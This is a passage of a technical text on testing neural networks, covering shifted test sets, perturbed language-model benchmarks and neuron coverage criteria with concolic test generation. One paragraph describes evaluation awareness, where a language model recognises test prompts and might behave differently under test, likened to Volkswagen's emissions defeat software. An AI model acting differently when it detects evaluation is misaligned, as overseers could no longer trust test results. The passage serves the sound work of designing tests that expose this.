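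Networks can easily learn that rule. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital system from the X-ray, it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. They also built training sets of 20,000 patients, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia the same but varying how much the rate differed between the two sources. When the two rates were equal, performance in Indiana matched the internal result. When they differed roughly tenfold, internal performance rose but performance in Indiana did not. This experiment is better evidence than the original comparison because only the rates changed. However, the Indiana data contained just 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% interval for the 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

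*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports a similar failure in DistilBERT, a small language model, when used to detect fake news. With articles split randomly into training and test sets, the detector's F1 was 0.999. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged articles that are fake) with recall (the share of fake articles that are flagged). When the test articles covered topics absent from training, F1 averaged 0.26 over five training runs, because the detector had learned to recognise where articles came from. F1 on the validation articles, which developers use to choose between models, was still above 0.999 in every run, so the usual development process would not have revealed the problem.

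Much of that drop came from a threshold that didn't suit the new topics. The best possible threshold for them would have given an F1 of 0.80. The detector could still rank articles fairly well, with an AUC of 0.946, but developers would need labelled articles on the new topics to find the right threshold.

### Networks with equal scores

Developers often train several networks and keep the one with the highest held-out accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) shows that one training procedure can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently under stress tests, which are tests on deliberately changed data. The paper calls such a procedure underspecified. Developers can't use held-out accuracy to choose among these networks.

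The WILDS dataset Camelyon17 is an extreme example. The networks look for tumours in images of breast cancer tissue, and the shifted test uses images from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that networks with 95% held-out accuracy had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. There are only two possible answers, so 50% is no better than guessing. The variation remained high after averaging each type of model over ten training runs, so the random numbers used in training did not cause all of it.

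Current models that work with images and text differ too, though by less. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models whose accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. The model that tied its reasoning steps more closely to what was in the video lost 4–7% less under a shift. The study covered only eight models, so it is modest evidence for that measure, but it is another case where models with similar held-out accuracy performed differently on shifted data.

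### When held-out accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Despite these results, held-out accuracy can still help predict performance on changed data. The best evidence comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, tested each on ordinary and shifted data, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models on the new ImageNet images and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images. When a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed, both accuracies changed together, so the model almost always stayed on the line.

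The line is straightest after a transformation called the probit, written Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve. Recht and colleagues had already given a simple model of why this might be. Suppose each image has a difficulty t, each network has a skill s, and the network classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation d, the network's accuracy is

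accuracy = Φ((s − m)/√(d² + 1))

Taking the probit of both sides gives a linear function of the skill s. Two test sets with different values of m and d give two linear functions of s, so the transformed accuracies lie on a line when plotted against each other.

For example, let d be 1 in both test sets and let m rise from 0 to 0.5. The accuracy of a network with skill 2 falls from 92.1% to 85.6%, while that of a network with skill 3 falls only from 98.3% to 96.1%. The second network loses fewer points although both face the same change in difficulty. A regular pattern of drops can therefore arise even if networks do not differ in robustness, though Recht and colleagues did not claim that this is the true explanation.

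Held-out accuracy may be a good guide for choosing between models even when it greatly overstates how well all of them will do. It is less reliable when the models have similar accuracy. Miller and colleagues' lines cover wide ranges of accuracy, but developers often choose between models a fraction of a percentage point apart. On the new ImageNet images, the model originally ranked first fell to third, and the one ranked fourth rose to first.

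A line also predicts accuracy only once testers know its slope and position, and finding these normally takes labelled examples of the shifted data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a method that uses unlabelled examples instead. Testers run several models on them and count how often each pair gives the same answer. Where accuracies follow a line, these agreement rates tend to follow one with the same slope and position. If the agreement rates do not lie on a line, this warns testers that the accuracies usually don't either. But *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting performance on shifted data, finds that current ones fail on groups defined by strong spurious correlations, where a warning would be most useful.

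### When the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions to the linear relationship between accuracy on the test set and accuracy on data that differ from it. On Camelyon17, the two accuracies did not follow a precise line. For CIFAR-10 pictures with ordinary random noise, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44, but this rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation between pixels as the pictures.

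Sometimes models with higher held-out accuracy do worse on shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in several datasets. In such cases, a developer who keeps the model with the best held-out accuracy will discard the models that would have done best in use.

According to Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, one possible cause is noisy training data combined with many features irrelevant to the label. To fit wrongly labelled examples, a model has to give some weight to irrelevant features. This does little harm on held-out data, where those features behave as they did in training, but it can cause many errors once a shift changes them. The paper proves a lower bound on the error under shift for linear classifiers, so the cause is well established for simple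 models and plausible for large ones.

Two papers from 2025 question how much the straight lines prove. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that popular benchmarks show a line because they contain no shifts in which a spurious feature becomes harmful. If cows stand on grass in the shifted pictures too, a network that identifies cows by the grass will still do well. On this view, the line results partly from which shifts researchers chose to test.

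Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, find reversals inside benchmarks that show a line overall. An invented example illustrates how the average can hide them:

| Part of the shifted test | Share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar backgrounds | 80% | 92% | 86% |
| Unfamiliar backgrounds | 20% | 50% | 65% |
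| All | 100% | 83.6% | 81.8% |

If A also has the higher held-out accuracy, the overall figures fit the line, even though A is 15 points worse on unfamiliar backgrounds. Salaudeen and colleagues used a search method called OODSelect to find subsets with this kind of reversal in widely used benchmarks. They report that some of these subsets contained more than half of the shifted test set.

A program that searches enough subsets will find some reversals by luck, so their existence alone is weak evidence. The researchers partly answer this objection by reporting that the images in a subset had something recognisable in common. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, they also separated out examples that are simply hard to classify. Their work means that a developer who knows which group matters should check the ranking within that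 group. It does not refute Miller and colleagues' measurements, which concern whole test sets.

### Altered questions for language models

The studies of photographs are out of date for the strongest systems. Most tests of language models consist of written questions, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, defines a language-model benchmark more broadly, as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. Testers can change any of these and check whether the score stays the same.

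*From Small to Large* (2026) gave twelve models the same medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Removing the options lowered mean accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%, and individual models dropped by about 24 to 40 points. Models with medical training depended on the options more than general models did, and the options made the gap between small and large models look smaller than it was.

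Lucky guesses explain little of the drop. If a model could answer a share k of the questions without seeing the options and picked at random from four options on the rest, it would score k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 82.3% gives a k of about 76%, so guessing would account for only 6 of the 31 points. Options also help a model rule out wrong answers and recognise a right one that it could not have produced. Some of the drop may come from the grading, since a written answer is harder to judge than a choice of letter. The lower figure is more relevant to clinical use, because real cases don't come with a list of possible answers.

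Models also do badly when a question has no correct answer. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) altered exam questions so that none of the options was correct, and accuracy fell substantially for all but one model. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) expanded 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests and ran o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini on them. These models reliably declined to answer when essential information was missing, but usually calculated an answer when a problem rested on an impossible premise. All four are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer models may well do better.

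*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how altered questions can also help to separate reasoning from recall. If testers change a problem's numbers, a model that reasons should change its answer, while one that remembers the original may repeat the old answer. If they only reword the problem, a model that reasons should give the same answer, while one that depends on memory may fail. Using both changes is safer than using either alone, because a model might get the new numbers wrong only because the calculation is harder.

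*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on well-known logic puzzles and on versions with small changes that altered their meaning. The best models solved nearly all the originals but far fewer of the altered versions, often because they gave the solution to the original puzzle. Prompting the models to think in a structured way narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Other evidence favours the strongest models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 automatic text and formatting changes to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Of the eight models tested, the leading commercial ones were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Refusals matter to users but are weak evidence about mathematical ability. Open-weight models did far worse, with average accuracy drops of up to 54%. They also became less accurate on later problems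 when they had to solve several in one session, which is probably closer to ordinary use than scrambled text is.

*PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models misuse stored information about their users, found little effect from rewording. On one type of misuse, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate fell from 36% to 34%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 68% to 76%. But the comparison used only 50 examples, so each percentage has a 95% interval of about 13 points either way, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

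Testers can also blame a model for a weakness in the benchmark. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) studies MNLI, a test in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every large language model tested scored between 93% and 98% on freshly written questions without surface cues, so these models could make the inference. Models could also answer many MNLI questions after the testers had removed words that a human reader would need, so MNLI failed to distinguish inference from guessing by surface cues. On ANLI, a benchmark whose designers had tried to remove those cues, all the systems fell close to chance after the testers removed the nouns.

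The results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that rewording or reformatting a question now has little effect on the strongest models, although it can still badly affect weaker ones. Changes to the task itself have larger effects, such as removing the answer options, altering a familiar puzzle or posing an impossible question that the model should reject. A high benchmark score is therefore better evidence of how well a model will perform in uses that resemble the benchmark's format than in open-ended ones.

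### Tests that a model can recognise

Every comparison so far has assumed that a system treats a test input as it would treat the same input in use. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars violated this assumption by recognising the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and running the pollution controls fully only then. Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to recognise a test, which it might do from numbered options, unusually tidy wording or obviously fictional companies. Zech and colleagues' hospital experiment shows how reliably a network can identify the source of its input from details that nobody meant to include. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it, but if the model does behave differently, adding more questions of the same kind will not reveal the difference. To check how recognisable a test is, testers can train a simple classifier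 to separate test prompts from real ones. They can then remove the cues the classifier relies on, see whether the model's behaviour changes, and compare the results with a sample of its behaviour in use.

### Running and reporting a shifted test

Testers should start from the intended use and list what will differ from the existing test data, such as the scanner, the patients or the way users ask questions. Where possible, they should change one thing at a time. For example, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) adds irrelevant text to graduate economics problems without changing the verified answers. Each problem is compared with its original version, so the added text is the likely cause of any difference in the results.

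The labelling rule must stay fixed, so new images need the same instructions and the same kind of labellers as the old ones. Engstrom and colleagues also mixed old and new images in the same grids so that labellers could not treat the two sets differently. For language models, the scoring rule should stay the same unless the test is meant to change the format, for example by removing the multiple-choice options. In that case, people should check a sample of the grades.

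The result is a gap between two accuracies, and it needs an interval. For two separate test sets of sizes n₁ and n₂ with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the standard error of the gap is

√(a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂)

When the second set consists of altered versions of the first, a paired calculation is usually more precise. Suppose a model answers 500 questions in both forms and gets 450 of the originals and 410 of the altered versions right. It gets 60 questions right only in the original form and 20 right only in the altered form. The gap is (60 − 20)/500, or 8 points, with a standard error of

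√(60 + 20 − (60 − 20)²/500)/500 ≈ 0.0175

or about 1.8 points. The 95% interval runs from about 4.6 to 11.4 points. Treating the two sets as separate would have given a wider one, from 3.7 to 12.3.

Results for small groups of examples can be unreliable. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) rewords 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional subjects, with about 17 questions in each of six subjects. A model that scores 80% on 17 questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 points either way. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), the smallest groups in most of the validation sets had only two examples, and the validation scores sometimes misled the researchers about which settings were best.

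Testers should use the exact network that will be deployed, because another with the same held-out accuracy may react differently to the shift. If developers retrain it on the failures, testers should run both test sets again. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), two vision-language models became better at examples of spurious correlations and worse at ordinary examples after training on more of the former.

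## Choosing what the tests must cover

A shifted test measures the effect of a change someone has thought of, and it needs labelled data. Testers who use a coverage criterion instead look for events inside the network that no test has yet produced, such as a particular neuron switching on. Measuring coverage needs no labels, because the neurons' values can be read without knowing the correct answer.

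### Requirements as formulas

Let R be the set of coverage requirements and T the test suite. Almost every criterion below defines coverage as

coverage = |{r ∈ R : T meets r}| / |R|

where the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. The percentage depends on R as much as on T, so the same suite can score 100% on one criterion and 5% on another.

Sun, Wu and colleagues write each requirement in a small formal language. A formula begins with "there is an input x such that", abbreviated ∃x, or with "there are two inputs x₁ and x₂ such that". The rest is a statement about neuron values. It can add and subtract values, multiply them by constants and compare the result with zero. It can also join comparisons with "and", negate them, or count how many in a list are true. If u₇[x] is the value of neuron 7 before ReLU on input x, the requirement that some test switches this neuron on is

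∃x. u₇[x] > 0

A tool can use this formula to measure coverage by looking for x among the tests already in the suite, which is quick. It can also use the formula to generate a test by looking for x among all possible inputs. This is much harder because deciding whether any suite could meet a given requirement is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

All requirements have the same form, so one test generator can work for many criteria. A tester can add a criterion by writing new formulas, without changing the generator. Sun, Wu and colleagues use this approach for neuron coverage, sign-sign coverage, neuron boundary coverage and Lipschitz coverage, which concerns how sharply a network's values change between nearby inputs.

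### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage (NC) requires each hidden neuron to be switched on by at least one test. Usman and colleagues call it a variant of statement coverage, and it has the same weakness.

The network that compares the top and bottom halves of a picture has two hidden neurons. An input of 0.8 and 0.3 switches on the first, and an input of 0.2 and 0.7 switches on the second, so two tests give 100% NC. If training had left a bias of −0.1 on the "bottom" output, both tests would still pass. But the network would wrongly answer "top" for a picture with values 0.50 and 0.55, because the outputs would be 0 for "top" and −0.05 for "bottom".

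In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues use a more general definition with a threshold t:

NC = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Here N is the set of neurons and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. (The formula in the paper has "for all x", but the text makes clear that one input is enough.) With t set to 0.75 and outputs rescaled, the 10,000 MNIST test images left many neurons uncovered.

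| Network | Neurons | NC of the full test set | Neurons never above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 52 | 57.7% | 22 |
| LeNet-4 | 148 | 76.4% | 35 |
| LeNet-5 | 268 | 83.6% | 44 |

These figures depend heavily on the rescaling, though they seem to show that a large test set exercises surprisingly little of a small network. For each input, Pei and colleagues rescale the outputs in a layer so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A neuron therefore counts as active only if its output is close to the highest in its layer. In the top-and-bottom network, an input of 0.51 and 0.50 gives hidden outputs of 0.01 and 0, which become 1 and 0 after rescaling, so a barely active neuron counts as fully active.

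Ma and colleagues also object that a rescaled value of 0.3 means different things on different inputs. They add that neurons differ in their typical outputs, so a single threshold is too strict for some of them. A threshold of zero with no rescaling is too lenient. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) found in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few ordinary inputs were then enough for high NC.

Pei and colleagues argue for NC on the grounds that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input, so if no test activates a neuron, a rule the network learned has gone untested. In their measurements on LeNet-5, a digit image activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, while images of different digits shared 46. This shows that activations reflect the content of the image, but it doesn't show that faults are more common where neurons have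 stayed inactive.

Their best example supports a stricter criterion than NC. A network that tells cars from faces might misclassify a clown because few pictures activate both the "nose" neuron and the "red" neuron. NC does not require a test that activates both together, because an ordinary face and a red car would cover them separately.

### How DeepXplore searches for inputs

DeepXplore tests several networks that do the same job, such as the three digit recognisers. It starts from a seed input to which they all give the same label, c, and picks one network, j, at random. It also picks a neuron n that no test has activated yet. It then changes the input in small steps to increase

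Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

where the sum runs over all networks except j. Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to label c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The first two terms drive network j's answer away from the others' answers, and the third raises the inactive neuron towards its threshold. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance these aims.

At each step, the program computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on this total, and adjusts the pixels accordingly. Training also uses gradients, but it changes the weights and keeps the input fixed. The tester can restrict the changes, for example to lightening or darkening the whole picture. When the networks give the new input different labels, the program adds it to the test suite.

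DeepXplore reached 100% neuron coverage on the MNIST networks in about seven seconds, starting from nine seed inputs, although Pei and colleagues had left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate.

Pei and colleagues also tested what the coverage term adds by running the search from 2,000 seeds, three times each with λ₂ = 1 and λ₂ = 0. With the term, NC was little more than one percentage point higher, and the program found 10–14% fewer disagreements. The inputs it found were 7–30% further from their seeds, which the researchers count as greater diversity. Distance from the seed is a rough measure of diversity, since a hundred inputs can all be far from their seeds in the same direction and reveal the same fault.

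### Ranges, extremes and the most active neurons

Ma and colleagues replaced the single threshold with separate bounds for each neuron. They run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output, low and high. Their *DeepGauge* criteria then use these bounds, or the order of the neurons within a layer:

- **k-multisection coverage** divides the range from low to high into k equal sections and requires a test in every section of every neuron.
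- **Neuron boundary coverage (NBC)** requires, for each neuron, one test with an output above high and one with an output below low.
- **Strong neuron activation coverage** keeps only the upper half of NBC. Ma and colleagues' reason is that very active neurons may carry useful learned patterns.
- **Top-k neuron coverage** requires each neuron to be among the k most active in its layer on some test. It needs neither a threshold nor the training data.

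All four can be expressed in the formal language above. For top-k coverage, the formula requires that fewer than k neurons in the layer have a larger output than the given one.

Smaller sections can help expose the fault in the top-and-bottom network. Suppose each hidden neuron's output ranged from 0 to 1 in training. With k = 10, the first section for the bottom-minus-top neuron runs from 0 to 0.1. Any picture with a brighter top half covers this section, because it turns the neuron off and makes its output 0. A suite can therefore cover all ten sections and miss the fault. With k = 20, the second section runs from 0.05 to 0.1, and any test strictly inside it makes the network answer "top" when the bottom is brighter. The choice of k therefore determines whether the suite is certain to include a failing test, and the tester makes that choice without knowing about the fault.

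Ma and colleagues measured these criteria on existing test images, including photographs classified by ResNet-50, a network with 94,059 neurons.

| Criterion | Setting | LeNet-5, 10,000 digits | ResNet-50, 5,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection | k = 1,000 | 68.5% | 43.0% |
| k-multisection | k = 10,000 | 37.2% | 22.8% |
| NBC | training range | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| NBC | range widened by one standard deviation each way | 1.1% | 0.9% |
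| Strong activation | training range | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| Top-k | k = 1 | 49.3% | 26.8% |
| Top-k | k = 3 | 72.4% | 42.3% |

The k-multisection figures should be compared with chance. If a neuron's outputs were spread evenly over its range, n random tests would hit about 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ of its k sections. With k = 10,000, that is 63% for LeNet-5's 10,000 tests, so its coverage of 37.2% is less poor than it looks. For ResNet-50's 5,000 tests it is only 39%, so some of that network's lower coverage comes from the smaller suite. These two figures alone therefore don't show that larger networks are harder to cover.

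The case for neuron boundary coverage (NBC) is that training gave the network no examples of what to do when a neuron's activation leaves its usual range. The training data score zero by construction, so any coverage comes from new behaviour. But an extreme activation may also come from an input nobody will ever submit. Sun, Huang and colleagues generated tests for VGG16, a large image classifier, and found that tests for boundary values tended to need bigger changes to the picture than tests for sign-sign coverage.

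Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns. A pattern lists the k most active neurons in every layer for one input. The measure is the number of different patterns that a suite produces, with no list of requirements to complete. The 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns in ResNet-50 even with k = 1, so on a large network this measure is little more than a count of the tests. In LeNet-1, 10,000 digits produced only 76 patterns with k = 1.

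### Sign-sign coverage

None of the criteria so far checks whether one neuron affects another. Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC to do this. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. They reason that neurons in later layers combine simpler features into more complex ones, so testers should check how a simple feature affects a complex one as well as whether each is present.

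Sign-sign coverage (SSC) has one requirement for each pair of neurons i and j in adjacent layers. There must be two tests, x₁ and x₂, such that

- neuron i changes sign between x₁ and x₂,
- every other neuron in i's layer keeps its sign, and
- neuron j changes sign.

"Sign" here means the sign of the neuron's value before ReLU, so a change of sign switches the neuron on or off. The two tests correspond to tests 1 and 2 for the thrust reverser, which differed only in whether the wheels were on the ground.

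The parallel with MC/DC is incomplete because a condition in a program has only two values, while a neuron's output can change a great deal while the neuron stays on. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* illustrates the difference with three neurons, A, B and C, that feed a decision neuron, which computes 2A − 7B + C from their outputs after ReLU.

| Neuron | Value on input (0.1, 0) | Value on input (0, −1) | Sign |
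|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −1 | changes |
| B | 0 | 2 | stays (zero counts as on) |
| C | −0.1 | −1 | stays |
| Decision neuron | 0.8 | −14 | changes |

These two tests cover the pair of A and the decision neuron, even though switching A off does not turn the decision neuron off by itself. It only lowers the decision from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. The rest of the fall, from 0 to −14, comes from B, whose value rises from 0 to 2 without changing sign. SSC is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than MC/DC. Testers can strengthen that evidence by also limiting how far the other neurons' values may move.

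Sun, Huang and colleagues define three more variants, which replace the change of sign with a large change of value in the condition, the decision or both. The tester has to decide what counts as large. In their experiments, the decision neuron's value had to at least double in one variant and grow fivefold in another. They describe these choices as experimental.

They also prove that full SSC implies full NC. A neuron that changes sign between two tests is on in one of them, so a neuron that no test switches on cannot belong to a covered pair. Full SSC is therefore at least as strict as full NC, but the proof doesn't apply to a suite with 80% SSC or show how many faults either criterion finds.

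### Distance from the training data

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) compare each test with the training data instead of looking at neurons one at a time. They define surprise as the difference between the network's behaviour on an input and on the training data, and argue that a good test is "sufficiently but not overtly surprising".

The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two ways to measure surprise. Both start from an activation trace, the list of neuron values that an input produces. The first is the distance from the input's trace to the closest trace in the training data. If a test gives the top-and-bottom network hidden values of 0.5 and 0, and the closest training trace is 0.4 and 0, the distance is 0.1. The second uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at every training trace and adds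 them up. The sum is high where training traces are common, so an input is surprising if the sum at its trace is low. To turn either measure into a coverage criterion, the tester divides the range of surprise into sections and counts how many the suite reaches.

This criterion accounts for combinations of neurons, which NC ignores, and its number of requirements does not grow with the network. But random noise can be very surprising yet useless as a test, so someone has to set an upper limit on the range. Kim and colleagues report that retraining on inputs sampled by surprise improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. This is good evidence that surprise helps to select training data, but the figure is a maximum, and the result does not show whether covering the range finds faults. *Machine Learning Testing* says that researchers still need to study how surprise relates to errors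 on natural inputs.

Surprise does not fit neatly into the concolic method. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance involves squares, which Sun, Wu and colleagues' formulas do not allow.

Researchers have kept proposing criteria since. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites HeatC, HashC and the path-based DeepPath, among others. Another criterion, NLC, uses the covariance of neuron outputs.

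### How many requirements, and what they cost

The number of requirements varies greatly between criteria. A network of reasonable size for MNIST could have 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and 10 outputs.

| Criterion | Calculation | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| NC, strong activation or top-k | one per hidden neuron | 200 |
| NBC | two per hidden neuron | 400 |
| SSC | 100 × 100 pairs of hidden neurons | 10,000 |
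| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 200 × 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Every activation pattern | up to 2²⁰⁰ | about 10⁶⁰ |

These counts depend on the version of the definition. Sun, Wu and colleagues restrict SSC to pairs of hidden neurons. The counting formula in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* also includes pairs with the input and output layers, which would give 89,400 requirements for the same network.

A few tests can cover a short list of requirements, because each test can meet many at once. Suppose each test switches on a random 30% of the 200 hidden neurons. Ten tests would leave about six neurons uncovered, and twenty would probably leave none. Real activations overlap more, so covering the last few neurons takes more tests. Once NC reaches 100%, adding tests cannot raise it, so a suite of twenty inputs can score the same as one of ten thousand.

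A long list of requirements takes much longer to complete. Each test covers at most one section per neuron, so k-multisection coverage with k = 1,000 needs at least 1,000 tests. However, ordinary images meet most of the 200,000 requirements without any search.

SSC has fewer requirements, but ordinary images meet hardly any of them. If each neuron were independently on for 30% of inputs, the chance that two images differ in the sign of exactly one neuron in a layer of 100 would be less than 1 in 10²¹. The 10,000 MNIST test images form only about 50 million pairs. Neurons are not independent, so the true chance is higher, but a tester will normally still have to construct the pairs. The case for using a constraint solver is therefore stronger for SSC than for NC.

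The solver's speed then determines how long testing takes. Sun, Huang and colleagues measured about 0.5 to 0.9 seconds per solver call on a laptop, for networks of roughly this size. With one call per requirement, 10,000 requirements take between 1.4 and 2.5 hours, which is acceptable. Two adjacent layers of 4,000 neurons have 16 million pairs, which would take about 130 days at 0.7 seconds each. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) left SSC out of its main experiments because of its "huge costs".

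Testers can shorten the list in several ways. Sun, Huang and colleagues kept only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision neuron, which would reduce the 10,000 requirements here to 1,000. On their ten small networks, coverage and the share of adversarial examples stayed about the same. For VGG16, they sampled 2,000 pairs at random, using groups of neurons instead of single ones. Usman and colleagues also replaced single neurons with feature maps, the groups of neurons that apply one learned filter across an image. These methods make SSC practical for larger networks, but the resulting coverage percentage applies only to the shortened list.

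### Requirements that no input can meet

Some requirements are impossible to meet. Suppose a neuron computes −x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 from two brightness values between 0 and 1. The result is always negative, so no valid picture can switch the neuron on. If one of 200 hidden neurons is like this, NC cannot exceed 99.5%.

NBC can have many impossible requirements if the tester measures a neuron's output after ReLU, where the lowest possible value is 0. If a neuron was off for at least one training image, its lower bound is 0 and no test can go below it. The LeNet-5 figures above fit this explanation, since the tests crossed about 40 of the 268 upper bounds but only 6 of the 268 lower ones. Ma and colleagues also suggest ReLU as the likely cause. Sun, Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the bounds on the value before ReLU, which can be negative. NBC percentages from the two papers are therefore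 not comparable.

SSC requirements can conflict with the network's weights. In the top-and-bottom network, one hidden neuron computes the opposite of the other. Unless the two halves are equally bright, one neuron is on and the other is off, so neither can change sign without the other changing too. If the network had a second hidden layer, ordinary pictures could not meet any SSC requirement between the two layers.

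A tool usually cannot distinguish an impossible requirement from a difficult one. Sun, Wu and colleagues' algorithm stops searching for a way to meet a requirement once it exceeds a computational limit, but this does not prove that the requirement is impossible. Neither does a gradient search that stops making progress. At 95% coverage, the suite may be complete because the other 5% of requirements are impossible, or the search may have needed more time. A verifier can sometimes settle the question by proving that no input in the permitted range meets the requirement.

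A useful report therefore gives the number of requirements met, the number proved impossible and the number still undecided. It also states the threshold or bounds, the value of k, any rescaling and which layers the tester left out. The tester should settle these choices before measuring coverage, because dropping layers with neurons that are hard to cover, or lowering a threshold, can raise coverage without any new tests.

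## Generating one new test input with a linear program

When a requirement is unmet, a concolic tester takes an existing test as its seed input and looks for a similar input that meets the requirement. Sun, Wu and colleagues compute this input with a linear program when they measure similarity by L∞ distance. A linear program is a problem of minimizing a linear formula subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers handle thousands of variables quickly, and they either return the best solution or report that the program is infeasible, meaning that no values satisfy all the constraints.

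The method relies on the fact that a linear program can encode a ReLU network's computation for any one activation pattern, though not the whole network. In 2025, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* still described concolic testing of networks as using a linear program built on the seed's activation pattern.

### The constraints for one activation pattern

Running the network on the seed shows which hidden neurons are on and which are off. For each hidden neuron, the tool then writes down how its value u depends on the outputs v₁, …, vₙ of the layer before, and what ReLU does to it:

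u = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ + b

if the seed switches the neuron on: u ≥ 0 and v = u

if the seed leaves the neuron off: u ≤ 0 and v = 0

The weights and the bias are constants. The variables are the input values and every neuron's u and v. The inequalities are necessary because v = u is true only when u ≥ 0. Without that constraint, the solver could return an input that switches the neuron off, and the rest of the solver's calculation would be wrong.

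All inputs that share the seed's activation pattern satisfy these constraints, and any input that satisfies them has that pattern, except that a neuron at exactly zero fits either case. Here is an invented network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

u₁ = x₁ − x₂

u₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

u₃ = ReLU(u₁) − 5·ReLU(u₂) − 0.25

score A = ReLU(u₃)

score B = 0.01

Neurons 1 and 2 form the first hidden layer and neuron 3 forms the second. The seed (0.6, 0.3) gives u₁ = 0.3, u₂ = −0.1 and u₃ = 0.05. Neurons 1 and 3 are on, neuron 2 is off, and the label is A because 0.05 is more than 0.01. With neuron 2 off, its term disappears from u₃, so the constraints for this pattern reduce to

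x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0

x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 0

x₁ − x₂ − 0.25 ≥ 0

These constraints describe a triangle within the permitted range of inputs, with corners at (0.25, 0), (1, 0) and (0.625, 0.375). Score A is x₁ − x₂ − 0.25 everywhere in the triangle. Outside it, at least one neuron has changed sign, so a different formula may apply.

### Reversing one sign

No input in that triangle switches neuron 2 on, so the solver needs a different pattern. Sun, Wu and colleagues construct it by keeping the signs of all neurons in earlier layers, reversing the sign of the target neuron, and dropping the constraints on all other neurons. Those others are in the same layer or a later one, so they cannot affect the target's value. Several patterns of the earlier layers might allow the target to switch on, but the tool must choose one before writing the linear program, and it uses the seed's.

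Many inputs may satisfy the new constraints, so the tool looks for the one closest to the seed. If the seed's values are t₁, t₂, …, it minimises a new variable d subject to

xᵢ − tᵢ ≤ d and tᵢ − xᵢ ≤ d, for every input value i

The smallest d that satisfies these pairs of inequalities is the L∞ distance, the largest change to any one input value. The inequalities let a linear program express this distance, even though taking a maximum is not a linear operation.

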